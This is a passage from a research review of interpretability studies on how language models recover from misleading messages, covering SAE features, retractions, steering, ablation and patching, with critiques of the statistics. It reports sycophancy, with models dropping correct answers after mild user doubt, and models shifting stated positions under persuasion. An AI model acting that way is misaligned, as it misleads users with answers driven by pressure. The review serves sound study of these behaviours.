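| All 16,000, on average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Neither group shows a real effect. The first appears to lose all its activity and regain only 5% at any question, but these features are active in 5% of readings anyway. Features active in 30% of readings would appear to regain 30%. The second group could be mistaken for features that detect manipulation.

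This is regression to the mean, in which a value chosen because it is extreme is usually closer to the average when measured again. It can also make recovery look better than it is. Suppose a feature's reading always varies around 5, and a researcher picks it because it was 7 after neutral comments and 3 after one-sided ones. The next reading will be about 5 on average, which looks like a 50% recovery even though there was no real loss. Choosing features by how far they fell therefore exaggerates the loss, but it can either raise or lower the measured recovery.

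*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes a case of selection by outcome. SAE probes seemed to beat ordinary ones on some very noisy datasets when the researchers compared the best test scores. After choosing the method on separate validation data instead, they could no longer reliably tell which was better, and they concluded that the earlier wins were probably due to chance.

Chance probably doesn't explain all of the Gemma result. bigsnarfdude names three features that fell in the 4B model. Two had been active at all six turns of the neutral conversation, and the third at five. A feature that is active at random 5% of the time would almost never be active at that many turns. The six turns share most of their text, so they are not independent tests, but these features do seem to respond to something in the neutral conversation.

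The features may respond to the neglected solution, but they could also respond to a list of several options or a balanced tone. The one-sided comments would remove either the list or the tone, and a pointed question about a colleague's claim would not restore them. If the features respond to one of these instead of the solution, the fall would be real but would reveal little about how the model represents the solution.

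### The "awareness" features

The evidence for the features that rose is weaker. In the 4B model, one was active at four of six turns in the one-sided conversation and one of six in the neutral one. The other two were each active at three turns in the one-sided conversation and none in the neutral one. If a thousand features were each active at a random quarter of turns, about 30 would by chance be active at three or more turns in the one-sided conversation and none in the neutral one.

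Even if the rise is real, it doesn't show that the features represent awareness of manipulation. One-sided comments contain warnings, advice and words about a technical weakness, and a feature for any of these would also become more active. A paper on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread says that many features concern syntax or the particular tokens used to express a decision, and that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations. Anyone looking for a large difference therefore has many activations to choose from.

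A feature's label is more convincing when it is based on the passages in unrelated text that activate the feature most strongly. *SAE features aren't causal* started with such evidence for 11 candidate features, whose clear, automatically written descriptions fitted self-monitoring, emotional language or hedging. An ablation experiment then tested whether these features cause models to report on their own processing, and the result was negative.

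The posts offer one other piece of evidence for awareness, from 20 earlier simulated campaigns with other agents. In 47% of them, at least one agent noted the bias in its written reasoning. This shows that some models can describe such framing, but it doesn't identify the features in Gemma that represent it.

### Ablation results

If awareness of manipulation competes with the task features inside the model, removing that awareness should restore them. To test this, bigsnarfdude zeroed the three strongest awareness features while the model responded to the one-sided comments. The task features recovered by 49.3% in the base 27B model but only 4.6% in the instruction-tuned one. The researcher concludes that instruction tuning separates noticing manipulation from resisting it, and that this separation grows with model size.

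The claim about size depends on which version of the results one uses. Another post by bigsnarfdude from the same month gives quite different figures for the 4B model, and a third version gives a different drop for the base model.

| Model | Fall in *Split Personality* | Fall in another version | Recovery after ablation in *Split Personality* | Recovery in another version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 56% | 79% | 30.2% | 8% |
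| 12B | 64% | – | 5.4% | 5.7% |
| 27B | 86.3% | 86% | 4.6% | – |
| 27B base | 91.9% | 97.3% | 49.3% | 49.3% |

With the first set of 4B figures, the fall grows steadily with model size, and recovery after ablation drops from 30.2% to 5.4%. With the second set, the smallest model has a larger fall than the 12B model, and recovery starts at 8%, so there is much less of a trend. None of the posts explains why the two sets differ, but different runs, features or formulas could be responsible.

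The contrast between the base and instruction-tuned models is larger and doesn't depend on the 4B figures. But the two models have different SAEs and different selected features, so the percentages don't describe the same features before and after training. The procedure converts the vector to features, sets three of them to zero and converts the result back. If it uses the SAE's reconstruction without adding back what the SAE missed, it changes much more than those three features. Zhao and colleagues found that this kind of replacement can ruin a model's answers. Removing three other features of similar strength would show how much of the 49.3% is related to awareness.

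The third version also reports a replication in Llama 3.1 8B, with an effect size of 1.51 for the instruction-tuned model and 0.50 for the base model. It gives no table for the replication and does not explain what the effect size compares. The result suggests that the pattern isn't limited to Gemma, but it is reported too briefly to offset the problems with the main experiment.

### Blocking attention and swapping vectors

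Two other interventions tested how the comments affect the task features. In the first, bigsnarfdude set the output of attention to zero at the tokens of the one-sided comments. This brought back about 0% in the instruction-tuned 27B model and 27% in the base model. The other post describes the test as blocking attention to those tokens, which is a different intervention. Zeroing attention's output at a token stops that token from receiving information from earlier ones, but later tokens can still attend to it and get information about the comment's words. A result near 0% therefore doesn't rule out that the model retrieves the comments when it answers.

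In the second, the researcher used activation patching, replacing the vector at one layer at a time with the vector from the neutral conversation. The best single layer restored 20.9% in the 4B model, nothing in the 12B model, 0.7% in the 27B model and 5.2% in the 27B base model. From this, the researcher concludes that the effect is spread across the whole network in the larger models.

The 4B result again differs between posts, and the other account says that patching 26 layers gave 0% every time. The researcher read the 12B model's features at layers 31 and 41. Replacing the vector at layer 31 with the neutral one should completely restore the features there, at least at the same token, because the SAE then receives the same input as in the neutral run. Getting 0% at every layer therefore suggests that the replacement didn't reach the tokens where the features were read, or that the features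 were read before the replacement. Until someone checks this, the result isn't evidence that the effect is spread out.

A smaller experiment by the same researcher is easier to interpret in principle. In *Adversarial Truth*, bigsnarfdude (2026) gave GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, a similar choice and measured the last token's attention to the neglected solution. Attention dropped after a one-sided message and mostly returned after a corrective one, so the effect was not permanent. However, the reported percentage drops in attention and in the probability of naming the solution match to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error, so the exact figures are unreliable.

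### What a sound replication would change

The 4B experiment would be easy to replicate. One version of *Split Personality* describes its code repository as private, but the post with the 79% figure links to a public one with six experiments and says that the 4B model takes about two minutes on a laptop. Rerunning the same code could settle whether the fall is 56% or 79%, but fixing the choice of features would require a new design.

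The researcher could choose features on one set of problems and measure them on others. A stricter test would also reverse the roles of the solutions, with comments steering the model away from the first solution in half of the conversations and away from the second in the other half. The activation of a feature that represents the first solution should fall only when the comments steer the model away from that solution. A feature for balanced discussion or for warnings would react the same way in both cases.

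Every question would also follow neutral comments in a matched run, and each would be asked in a separate copy of the conversation. It's unclear from the write-ups whether the five questions were asked one after another. If they were, the model's answer to one question could have affected the measurement at the next.

A linear probe would be a useful second measure. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that ordinary probes detected harmful requests almost perfectly, even with new kinds of jailbreak, while their overall results for SAEs were negative. *intentional control of internal states in gemma 3 27b* has already measured the same concept with SAE features and by other methods in one of the models at issue. Comparing probe and SAE results would be especially interesting in the 4B model, where Lampinen and colleagues' probe showed little reliable change, although in very different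 conversations.

The behavioural test should also require more than naming a solution. For example, the model could divide ten further trials among the three solutions. If it gave the neglected solution as many trials as it does after neutral comments, while features chosen on other problems stayed well below their matched readings, the model's answers really would have recovered without the features. If both the trial count and the features returned to the matched level, the low figures from April 2026 would most likely reflect the choice of features and the missing control.

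## What models answer after a retraction or a long conversation

A model's answer is easier to score than its features, and it is what the user sees. But a model can answer correctly while its feature readings are low, as in the Gemma 3 tests with one-sided comments. If it answers wrongly after a correction, the old message may still be influencing it, or it may have overcorrected. Researchers can tell these causes apart only by asking questions on which the two would lead to different answers.

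### Withdrawing a reason but not the answer

Park and colleagues wrote such questions for *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*. A model first answers a question from a set of evidence. The user then withdraws part of the evidence and asks again, with the whole conversation, including the model's first answer, still in the context. The remaining evidence supports the same answer as before in half of the cases and a different one in the other half.

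The simplest task is the candidate selection mentioned earlier. The rule is to choose the candidate with priority or, if no one has priority, the one with the highest score. In both cases below, the user withdraws the priority after the first answer.

| Case | Scores | Who has priority | First answer | Right answer after the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer should stay | A 7, B 9, C 5 | B | B | B |
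| Answer should change | A 7, B 9, C 5 | A | A | B |

Ten open-weight models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, got almost every first answer right. After the retraction, their accuracy averaged 93.1% when the answer should change but only 46.7% when it should stay the same. Asking the models for a brief reason before the answer raised accuracy in the cases where it should stay the same to 74.5%.

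The errors in the first case are overreactions to the retraction. Lingering influence from the withdrawn statement can't explain them, because that statement favoured B, which is still the right answer. Many of the errors are consistent with a model dropping the candidate whose priority the user withdrew and choosing the better of the other two. This method is always right when the answer should change and always wrong when it should stay the same. OLMo-3-7B came very close to this pattern, with accuracies of 98.9% and 0.2% respectively.

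The models' written reasons sometimes show the mistake. In one example, candidate S loses priority but still has the highest score, 837. Gemma 3 12B and 27B both state the rule correctly but then choose X, writing that its score of 774 is the highest.

Few of the models scored near the average of 46.7%. When the answer should stay the same, Qwen3-32B scored 97.8% and Llama-3.1-8B 91.1%, but Qwen3-14B scored only 17.1%. Size alone doesn't explain these differences.

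### Three other tasks

Park and colleagues adapted three further tasks from existing tests. In one, the model must say where a person is after a series of reported movements. In the other two, FOLIO and ProofWriter, it must decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. The table shows average accuracy, and the figures in brackets are the results after a brief reason.

| Task | First answer | After withdrawal, answer should stay | After withdrawal, answer should change |
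|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100% | 46.7% (74.5%) | 93.1% (91.8%) |
| Movements | 76.1% | 64.5% (79.8%) | 56.4% (80.1%) |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% (53.5%) | 81.3% (80.9%) |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% (41.2%) | 42.3% (58.4%) |

The logic tasks show the same gap, but they are harder to interpret. The models got many first answers wrong, so some of the later errors are unrelated to the withdrawal. Whenever the answer should change, the correct new answer is "Unknown", so a model that answers "Unknown" after any withdrawal would get all of those cases right without checking what still follows.

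The movement task is the exception because models did slightly worse on it when the answer should change. Suppose Mary went to the kitchen and then to the garden, and the user withdraws the second report. If a model still answers "garden", the withdrawn report may be influencing it. If it answers "Unknown", it has failed to use the first report, which still places her in the kitchen. Accuracy doesn't distinguish these errors, so a test of recovery should also record which wrong answer the model gave.

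If a model in the battery conversation answers after the correction that the coating's reliability is unclear, the colleague's remark may still be influencing it. Or the model may be discounting all the tests because of the faulty charger, even those of the 48 cells that passed. A probe for "this finding has good support" would give a low reading in both cases.

### Instructions, training and blocked attention

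Telling models how to reconsider helped only a little. Park and colleagues instructed models to judge from the remaining evidence and to keep their earlier answer if that evidence still supported it. Across five models, these instructions raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points when the answer should not change, compared with 1.4 points for general advice to be careful. These gains are uncertain because the runs without instructions started from separately generated first answers.

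Fine-tuning worked much better. Training on one task raised accuracy on new examples of that task by 31.5 to 53.2 points in cases where the model should keep its answer. The models can therefore learn to keep a justified answer. But what they learn may be specific to the task, because training on candidate selection raised accuracy on the other three tasks by only 2.0 to 6.0 points.

The researchers also tested whether the second answer depends on the original evidence or on the model's first answer. They blocked the last prompt token from attending to one or the other at every layer. In the selection task, when the answer should stay the same, nine models averaged 51.3% without blocking. Blocking the first answer raised this average by only 0.9 points, while blocking the evidence lowered it by 12.3 points.

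The first answer may still have an influence, because the tokens of the withdrawal message and the repeated question could attend to it and pass its information to the last token. The average also combines opposite effects, since blocking the first answer raised accuracy by 22.2 points in Qwen3-4B and lowered it by 17.9 points in Gemma 3 4B. Park and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive because the runs with and without blocking used different software and separately generated first answers.

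### Behaviour that continues from one reply to the next

Without correction, models tend to repeat the behaviour of their previous reply. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured this for wrong factual answers, refusals and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with an answer the user suggests. They built conversations of 20 alternating turns by joining similar questions from existing datasets, and recorded whether each reply showed the behaviour.

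They treated the sequence of replies as a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of the next state depends only on the current one. With "yes" for a reply that shows the behaviour and "no" for one that doesn't, their measure of persistence is

$$\text{trace} = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{yes}) + P(\text{no} \mid \text{no})$$

For harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench dataset, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after a reply that was not a refusal. The trace is the probability of refusing after a refusal plus the probability of not refusing after a non-refusal, or 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57. It would be 1 if the previous reply made no difference, and the excess of 0.57 equals the difference between the two refusal rates. In a Markov chain, this difference is multiplied by 0.57 with each further reply, falling to about 0.32 after two replies and 0.19 after three.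 The effect probably lasts somewhat longer in real conversations, because Simhi and colleagues found that the second and third replies back also had a small effect.

Their second measure is the angle between two average residual-stream vectors, one for answers with the behaviour and one for answers without it. They took the vectors at the first token of each answer, 85% of the way through the model. The three open models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

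| Behaviour and dataset | Trace, average of three models | Angle, lowest to highest | Trace with the question held fixed, Llama only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 10° to 12° | 1.03 |
| Wrong answers, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 6° to 14° | 1.03 |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 43° to 67° | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 34° to 54° | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user suggests the right answer | 1.33 | 15° to 28° | 1.20 |
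| Sycophancy, user suggests a wrong answer | 1.14 | 23° to 28° | 1.13 |

Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, the trace and the angle had a rank correlation of 0.78. Simhi and colleagues describe this as a "geometric trap", in which a model's internal state does not easily move from one region to another. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose internal states are not public, had traces between 0.99 and 1.40.

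The correlation is weaker evidence for a trap than it appears. The combinations cluster by behaviour, with refusal high on both measures and wrong answers low on both, so the correlation partly reflects a difference between a few behaviours. A refusal also tends to open with different words from an ordinary answer, which could produce a large angle at the first token whatever came before. When the researchers shuffled the questions so that the topic kept changing, the angles stayed about the same but most of the persistence disappeared.

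Some of the persistence may come from the order of the questions, because a hard question tends to follow another hard one. The last column comes from a test that reduces this problem by comparing replies to the same question after different previous replies. The traces, which are sums of the probabilities that Simhi and colleagues report, are still above 1, but those for refusal are much closer to 1. The comparison is rough because the last column covers one model and a smaller set of questions, but it suggests that the previous reply has a real effect and that the main figures overstate it.

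In a test of recovery, an error after a correction may be part of a run of errors on hard questions. A matched control would show how often the model gets the question wrong anyway.

### Stated positions and actions

A model's actions may also differ from its stated positions. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured stated positions and actions before and after a long task. They measured positions by asking the model to choose between two opposing statements, and actions by giving it a task with several tools or options, each of which implied a position. For example, a model asked about veganism might later have to choose a restaurant.

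In some tasks, another model argued with the tested model about moral dilemmas and safety questions for up to ten rounds. In others, the tested model read political texts of up to 80,000 words or searched the web for material.

| Model and task | Stated positions that changed | Actions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, persuasion with facts | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
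| Grok 4, reading | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5, web research | 1.7% | 9.9% |

How much a model's statements change doesn't reliably show how much its actions change, or the reverse. GPT-5's statements changed more than its actions under persuasion, while Claude Sonnet 4 did the opposite in debate. In persuasion, most of the change in stated positions came in the first few rounds, but actions kept changing after that. So after a correction, the model in the battery conversation might call the coating reliable and still leave it out of a parts order.

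The largest percentages probably overstate how easily models change their positions in general. For the safety questions, Geng and colleagues picked contested requests, which one model in a pair accepted and the other refused. The main comparisons also lack a matched control, and some of the smaller changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

Geng and colleagues use "belief" to mean what a model says and does, and leave the study of its internal states to future work. They took the second measurement immediately after the task, so they don't know how long the changes last or whether later messages would reverse them.

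### A correction as added evidence

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* offers a way to estimate how much a correction should achieve. It treats a conversation as evidence that a model adds up. For a concept $c$, such as a certain personality, and a conversation $x$ with $N$ examples of it, the log odds of the concept are

$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{1 - p(c \mid x)} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a\,m$$

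Here $b$ is the model's starting inclination, $\gamma$ sets how much the examples count, and $\alpha$ makes each further example count for less. The last term applies when researchers steer the model with strength $m$, and $a$ is the effect per unit of strength. The probability of an answer that fits the concept is an S-shaped function of the total. A few more examples can change the answer abruptly when the odds are near even, but have little effect when they are far from even.

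The researchers fitted $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ to the average answers of Llama-3.1-8B after up to 128 examples of personalities such as narcissism. At steering strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's answers. But all the examples in a conversation favoured the same concept, so applying the formula to a correction is an extrapolation.

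The theory behind the formula includes a count of the examples that conflict with each concept. If $n$ examples favour the concept and $k$ later ones contradict it, the middle term becomes $\gamma\,(n-k)/(n+k)^{\alpha}$. With $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and 16 examples in favour, the term is 4. One counterexample lowers it to 3.6, a recovery of 9%. Four lower it to 2.7, a recovery of 33%, and it takes 16 to cancel the effect. One should therefore expect partial recovery when a correction adds less evidence than the contaminating messages did, even if nothing in the model resists the correction. In the chakras conversation, the probe's margin partly returned after the self-critique, which is consistent with this explanation but also with a change of role.

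But a good correction can do more than a counterexample. The message about the faulty charger explains why the two cells failed, so the failures are no longer evidence about the coating. A reader who reasons well would give the colleague's remark no weight and recover completely after a single message. Whether a model does this probably depends on how the correction is worded and whether it gives a reason.

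The formula also doesn't predict the overreactions Park and colleagues found, in which many models seem to have treated the withdrawal of B's priority as evidence against B.

If models add up evidence, that would also explain why their answers can seem to recover sooner than an internal reading. Suppose the log odds of the right answer start at 4, fall to −1 after a misleading message and rise to 2 after a correction. Its probability goes from 98% to 27%, then to 88%.

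| What the researcher measures | Before | After the message | After the correction | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log odds | 4 | −1 | 2 | 60% |
| Probability of the right answer | 98% | 27% | 88% | 86% |
| Most likely answer | Right | Wrong | Right | 100% |

A linear probe's score often behaves like log odds, so a score that has recovered 60% and an answer that has fully recovered may reflect the same internal state. Researchers who want to compare answers with probe scores should record the probability of each possible answer as well as the answer the model gives.

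### When a model takes back its own answer

Two studies link changed answers to internal readings more directly. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied errors that a model could in principle correct by itself. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton when asked for a politician born in New York City, but give a different birthplace when asked about her separately. They collected such wrong answers and let the model continue writing after them. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters retracted between 1.5% and 25.8% of these answers.

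Yang and Jia then trained a linear probe on right and wrong answers to other questions and applied it just after the model's answer. The probe was poor at predicting whether the answer was correct, but much better at predicting whether the model would retract it. They conclude that the probe reads the model's "momentary belief", which can differ from the answer the model gives when asked separately. This fits Tran's evidence that a truth probe may follow the answer a model has settled on.

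To test cause and effect, the researchers pushed the vector at the last token of the answer along a similar direction. Pushing towards "incorrect" made the models take back more than 70% of all answers, while pushing towards "correct" made them take back almost none. The push towards "incorrect" didn't make the models better at identifying wrong answers, though. In one version of the test with Llama-3.1-8B, only about half of the answers the model took back were wrong.

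Most of the effect passed through the value vectors stored at the answer token. On one dataset, copying only these vectors into an unsteered Llama-3.1-8B raised the share of wrong answers it retracted from 57% to 98%, as much as full steering did. Copying the attention weights raised it only to 59%. A model's assessment of its own answer can therefore stay in the cache, where a later correction cannot change it, and influence what the model writes next. Yang and Jia did not test corrections from a user, since their models got no further message.

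### Giving way to a doubtful user

In ordinary conversations, models often change an answer because the user objects. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked two small models factual questions and followed each answer with a mild objection, such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They gave no evidence and suggested no other answer. Gemma 3 4B still changed 40.7% of its correct answers to incorrect ones, and Llama 3.2 3B changed 51.7%.

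Genadi and colleagues trained probes to detect this kind of change and used the probes' directions to steer a few attention heads. This lowered the rates to 34.4% and 25.0%, compared with 45.1% and 42.7% when steering in random directions. The heads whose probes worked best attended mainly to the user's doubt and the model's apology. One steered reply still included an apology for the first answer but then gave the same correct answer again, so counting apologies would be a poor way to measure changed answers.

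They also compared their sycophancy direction with a truthfulness direction from earlier work. In Gemma, steering towards truthfulness made the model's first and second answers more accurate but hardly changed how often it gave way. Steering against sycophancy made it give way less often, with little effect on the accuracy of its first answers. The two directions were slightly opposed on average, with a cosine similarity of −0.22.

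A model can therefore probably change its answer under pressure while a truth probe's reading stays much the same. This is an inference, because Genadi and colleagues did not apply a truth probe before and after doubt was expressed. It doesn't contradict Yang and Jia, whose experiments had no user for the model to agree with. In the battery conversation, the colleague's remark might lower the model's assessment of the evidence or just make the model more likely to agree with the colleague.

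The same doubt applies to an answer that returns to normal after a correction, since the model may just be deferring to the correction. Researchers could check this by including false corrections, such as a message that blames a faulty charger for the 48 successes. The first message reports that an outside laboratory got the same figure, which is evidence against that explanation. If the model accepts false corrections as readily as true ones, its right answers after the true ones are weak evidence that it has reassessed the coating. A truth probe at the final question, in both versions of the conversation, would then show whether the reading depends on the evidence or on the most recent message.

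## What interventions on features show

A feature's reading may follow the evidence through a conversation even if the model doesn't use that feature to answer. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the feature inside the model and measure how the output changes.

### Features that predict without influencing

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of refusals. A probe on one layer may predict whether a model will refuse a request, but only an intervention can show that the layer affects refusals, and only for the kinds of prompts tested.

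*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes features that become active only at or after the words of a false statement. These features can help detect the error, but changing them can't prevent it because they activate too late to cause it. Other features may respond to words that merely accompany a concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) checks for this by inserting three of a feature's most activating tokens into text that contains no reasoning. If the activation rises a lot, the feature probably isn't about reasoning.

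Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, compared how well SAE features predict errors with how much they influence answers in two small Gemma 3 models. Using features from the end of a multiple-choice question, their classifiers could tell wrong answers from right ones with an average score of 0.715, where guessing gives 0.5. They then excluded features that depended heavily on the format or wording, and changed the remaining candidates one at a time in the question or the answer options. In 41,280 tests, this turned 35 wrong answers into right ones and 36 right answers into wrong ones. The selected features are therefore nearly useless for correcting errors, though they do have some influence, since they repaired 0.189% of wrong answers compared with 0.058% for randomly chosen active features.

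### Steering, ablation and patching

Steering adds a direction to the model's activation vector. Ablation removes a feature's contribution. Activation patching replaces part of the model's state with the same part from another run. For a vector $x$ and a feature with activation $f$ and decoder direction $d$, they are

$$\text{steering: } x + m\,d \qquad \text{ablation: } x - f\,d \qquad \text{patching one feature: } x + (f_{\text{other}} - f)\,d$$

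Here $m$ is a strength that the researcher chooses, and $f_{\text{other}}$ is the feature's activation in the other run.

If steering at strength $m$ changes the answer, the direction can influence the answer at that strength. This doesn't show that the feature normally does so, because $m$ may be far larger than any activation the model produces without steering. Ablation tests whether the model needs the feature. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that patching can test either sufficiency or necessity. Copying a feature from a clean run into a contaminated one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying it from the contaminated run into the clean one tests whether the feature's clean value is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

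The two tests can disagree. Suppose a misleading message switches off features A and B, and the model's good judgement depends on them in one of two ways:

| What the judgement requires | Restore only A in the contaminated run | Remove only A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | Judgement stays poor | Judgement fails |
| Either A or B | Judgement returns | Judgement stays good |

A researcher who ran only one of these tests could wrongly conclude that A doesn't matter. Ablation can also understate a component's role because other components may compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup components made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

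A successful patch can also mislead, because it may change the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that a direction may combine two unrelated parts: one that differs between the runs but has no effect on the output, and one that affects the output but normally stays the same. Patching along this direction uses the difference in the first part to change the second, which then changes the output.

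### Recovery while the disturbance continues

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) reports that models sometimes return to a request while researchers are still steering them away from it. The researchers gave five models 38 everyday requests, such as explaining how to calculate probability. At every token of the reply, they added the direction of an SAE feature unrelated to the request. They excluded the 100 features most active in a normal reply and features with abstract labels. They set each feature's steering strength so that first attempts would score about 30 out of 100 on average.

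Another language model divided each reply into attempts, counting a new attempt only where the reply explicitly began again, for example with "Wait, that's not right". It gave each attempt up to 100 points for answering the request and avoiding the added topic. Endogenous steering resistance (ESR) is the share of all replies that contain more than one attempt and whose last attempt scored higher than the first.

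In one reply, Llama-3.3-70B explained probability in terms of standing and sitting positions, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation. The score rose from 0 to 75. Of this model's 4,877 replies, 7.4% contained several attempts and 3.8% counted as ESR. The four smaller models stayed below 1%. In 7,892 replies without steering, no model started again. The 3.8% figure includes only explicit self-correction, because replies that drift back to the topic without announcing it are not counted.

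To look for features involved in these restarts, McKenzie and colleagues paired each request either with its own reply or with a reply to another request. They found 26 features whose activations differed between the two sets. Ablating all 26 during steering lowered the share of replies with several attempts from 7.4% to 5.5%, a 25% reduction, and lowered ESR from 3.8% to 2.8%. Ablating random features with similar activation frequency and strength gave 7.9% and 4.2%. This is good evidence that the 26 features contribute to explicit restarts, but most restarts still happened without them, so the model doesn't depend on them entirely.

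In a further check on 20 new requests, ESR fell from 5.0% to 3.8% when the researchers ablated all 26 features, and to 3.3% or 2.9% when they ablated only some of them. Each condition had about 240 replies, so these differences amount to three to five replies, and the check adds little evidence.

The researchers ran two controls to examine what the model might be responding to. In the first, they gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic reply and let it continue. It started again in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those attempts were improvements. A model can therefore start again just from reading off-topic text in its own reply, without being able to detect the added vector.

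The second control tested whether on-topic text is enough to keep a steered reply on topic. Steered continuations scored 8.7 without such text and 30.4 after an on-topic passage of matched length. The model's own text after a self-correction scored 54.5. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic text explains only about half of the improvement. But part of the remaining gap may come from selection, because the self-corrections were taken from ESR episodes, which by definition end with a better attempt, while the matched continuations didn't have to improve.

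These results suggest that a good answer is not reliable evidence of internal recovery. The steering was still active after the restart, and the corrected explanation of probability still contained an odd reference to a law of optics. The 26 features also remained elevated. Their average activation fell from 0.0119 in off-topic text to 0.0058 after the correction, which is 66% of the way to the 0.0027 average in replies that needed no correction.

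### Adding a vector is different from adding a message

These experiments disturbed the model with a vector, whereas a colleague's misleading remark is text. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* gives a formula in which steering adds the same amount to the log odds whatever the messages contain. The effect of steering on the answer's probability therefore depends on how much evidence is already in the conversation.

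Suppose the log odds of an answer start at −6 and rise by $\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ examples that favour it. The answer reaches even odds after 36 examples, or after only 16 if steering adds 2 to the log odds. This steering raises the answer's probability from 2% to 12% after 4 examples, and from 18% to 62% after 20. A vector that seems weak in a short conversation could therefore reverse the answer in a longer one.

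A correction can also retract an earlier message, for example with "disregard what the colleague wrote", but it cannot retract a vector. If researchers add the vector at every token, it keeps affecting the model while the model processes the correction. However, an off-topic reply is easier to recognise as a mistake than a false but plausible remark about a battery. Because of these differences, ESR is weak evidence about how well models recover from misleading messages.

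An instruction can still help a model resist a steering vector. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and return to the topic if it noticed a digression, the share of its replies with several attempts rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, and ESR rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. About half of the replies with several attempts improved with or without the instruction, so the instruction made the model try again more often but didn't make those attempts more successful.

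### The same feature can have different effects

Restoring a feature is useful only if the researcher knows what it does in the conversation at hand. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested how much a feature's effect varies. They used Gemma-2-2B and three types of SAE at one layer. In each context $c$ where a feature $j$ was active, they ran the model with the SAE's reconstruction, once with the feature and once without it, and compared the logits, the scores that the model gives to each possible next token:

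$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = \phi\big(D(z - z_j e_j)\big) - \phi\big(D(z)\big)$$

Here $z$ is the list of feature activations, $z_j e_j$ is the part belonging to feature $j$, $D$ is the decoder, and $\phi$ is the rest of the model. Removing a feature always changes the reconstruction along the same direction, but the output of the later layers also depends on the rest of the text, so the change in the logits can vary. For example, removing a feature for France might lead a model to favour "Japan" after one prompt and "Spanish" after another.

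For each feature, Hoang and colleagues collected these changes from up to 64 contexts and tested whether they shared one direction, varied within a few directions, or were more scattered. They compared features for stable facts, such as which country a city is in, with features involved in operations such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt.

Only 25 of the 10,632 factual features with enough data had a single shared direction. Between 14% and 36% varied within a few directions, depending on the type of SAE. For the features involved in operations, 159 of 239 results fitted none of the patterns. Of the other 80, 74 were diffuse and only three had one shared direction. The lack of a shared direction makes sense for copying, since copying "apple" and copying "car" have to raise different logits.

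Consistent activation can help to find groups of features that matter, but it doesn't predict which answers a single feature will favour. The researchers chose the features for operations because they were active in at least 90% of correctly answered examples, with similar consistency across prompts. They then ablated each group together. In one task, removing nine features lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active random features left it at 93.6% on average. Removing the selected group lowered accuracy more than removing random ones in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, although the drop ranged from 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points.

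The direction whose steering effect reversed after the chakras conversation fits this pattern. In the battery conversation, restoring a feature that represents good support might make "yes" a more likely answer to "Is the coating reliable?" but have little effect when the user asks whether to order more of the coating.

### How sensitive steering is in Llama 3.1

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examined individual features in Llama 3.1 8B, using SAEs for all 32 layers. Some worked as their labels suggested. Strengthening a coffee feature in layer 18 changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. But a layer 29 feature labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin". Suppressing that feature in a sentence about a funeral made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin".

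Small differences in strength sometimes had surprising effects:

| Label of the feature | Start of the text | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | My favorite sport is | Baseball | Soccer at strength 1, tennis at 2 |
| Effects of coffee on health | My favorite drink is | Margarita | Coffee at strength 5, tea at 6 and 8 |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | An example for a bird is | Hummingbird | American robin at 2, 5 and 10 |

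Steering worked best in middle layers. In early layers it tended to produce chaotic text, and in late layers it often did little. Context also affected activation in ways that were not evident from the labels. A feature labeled as being for drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active after "cup of", even in "cup of poison".

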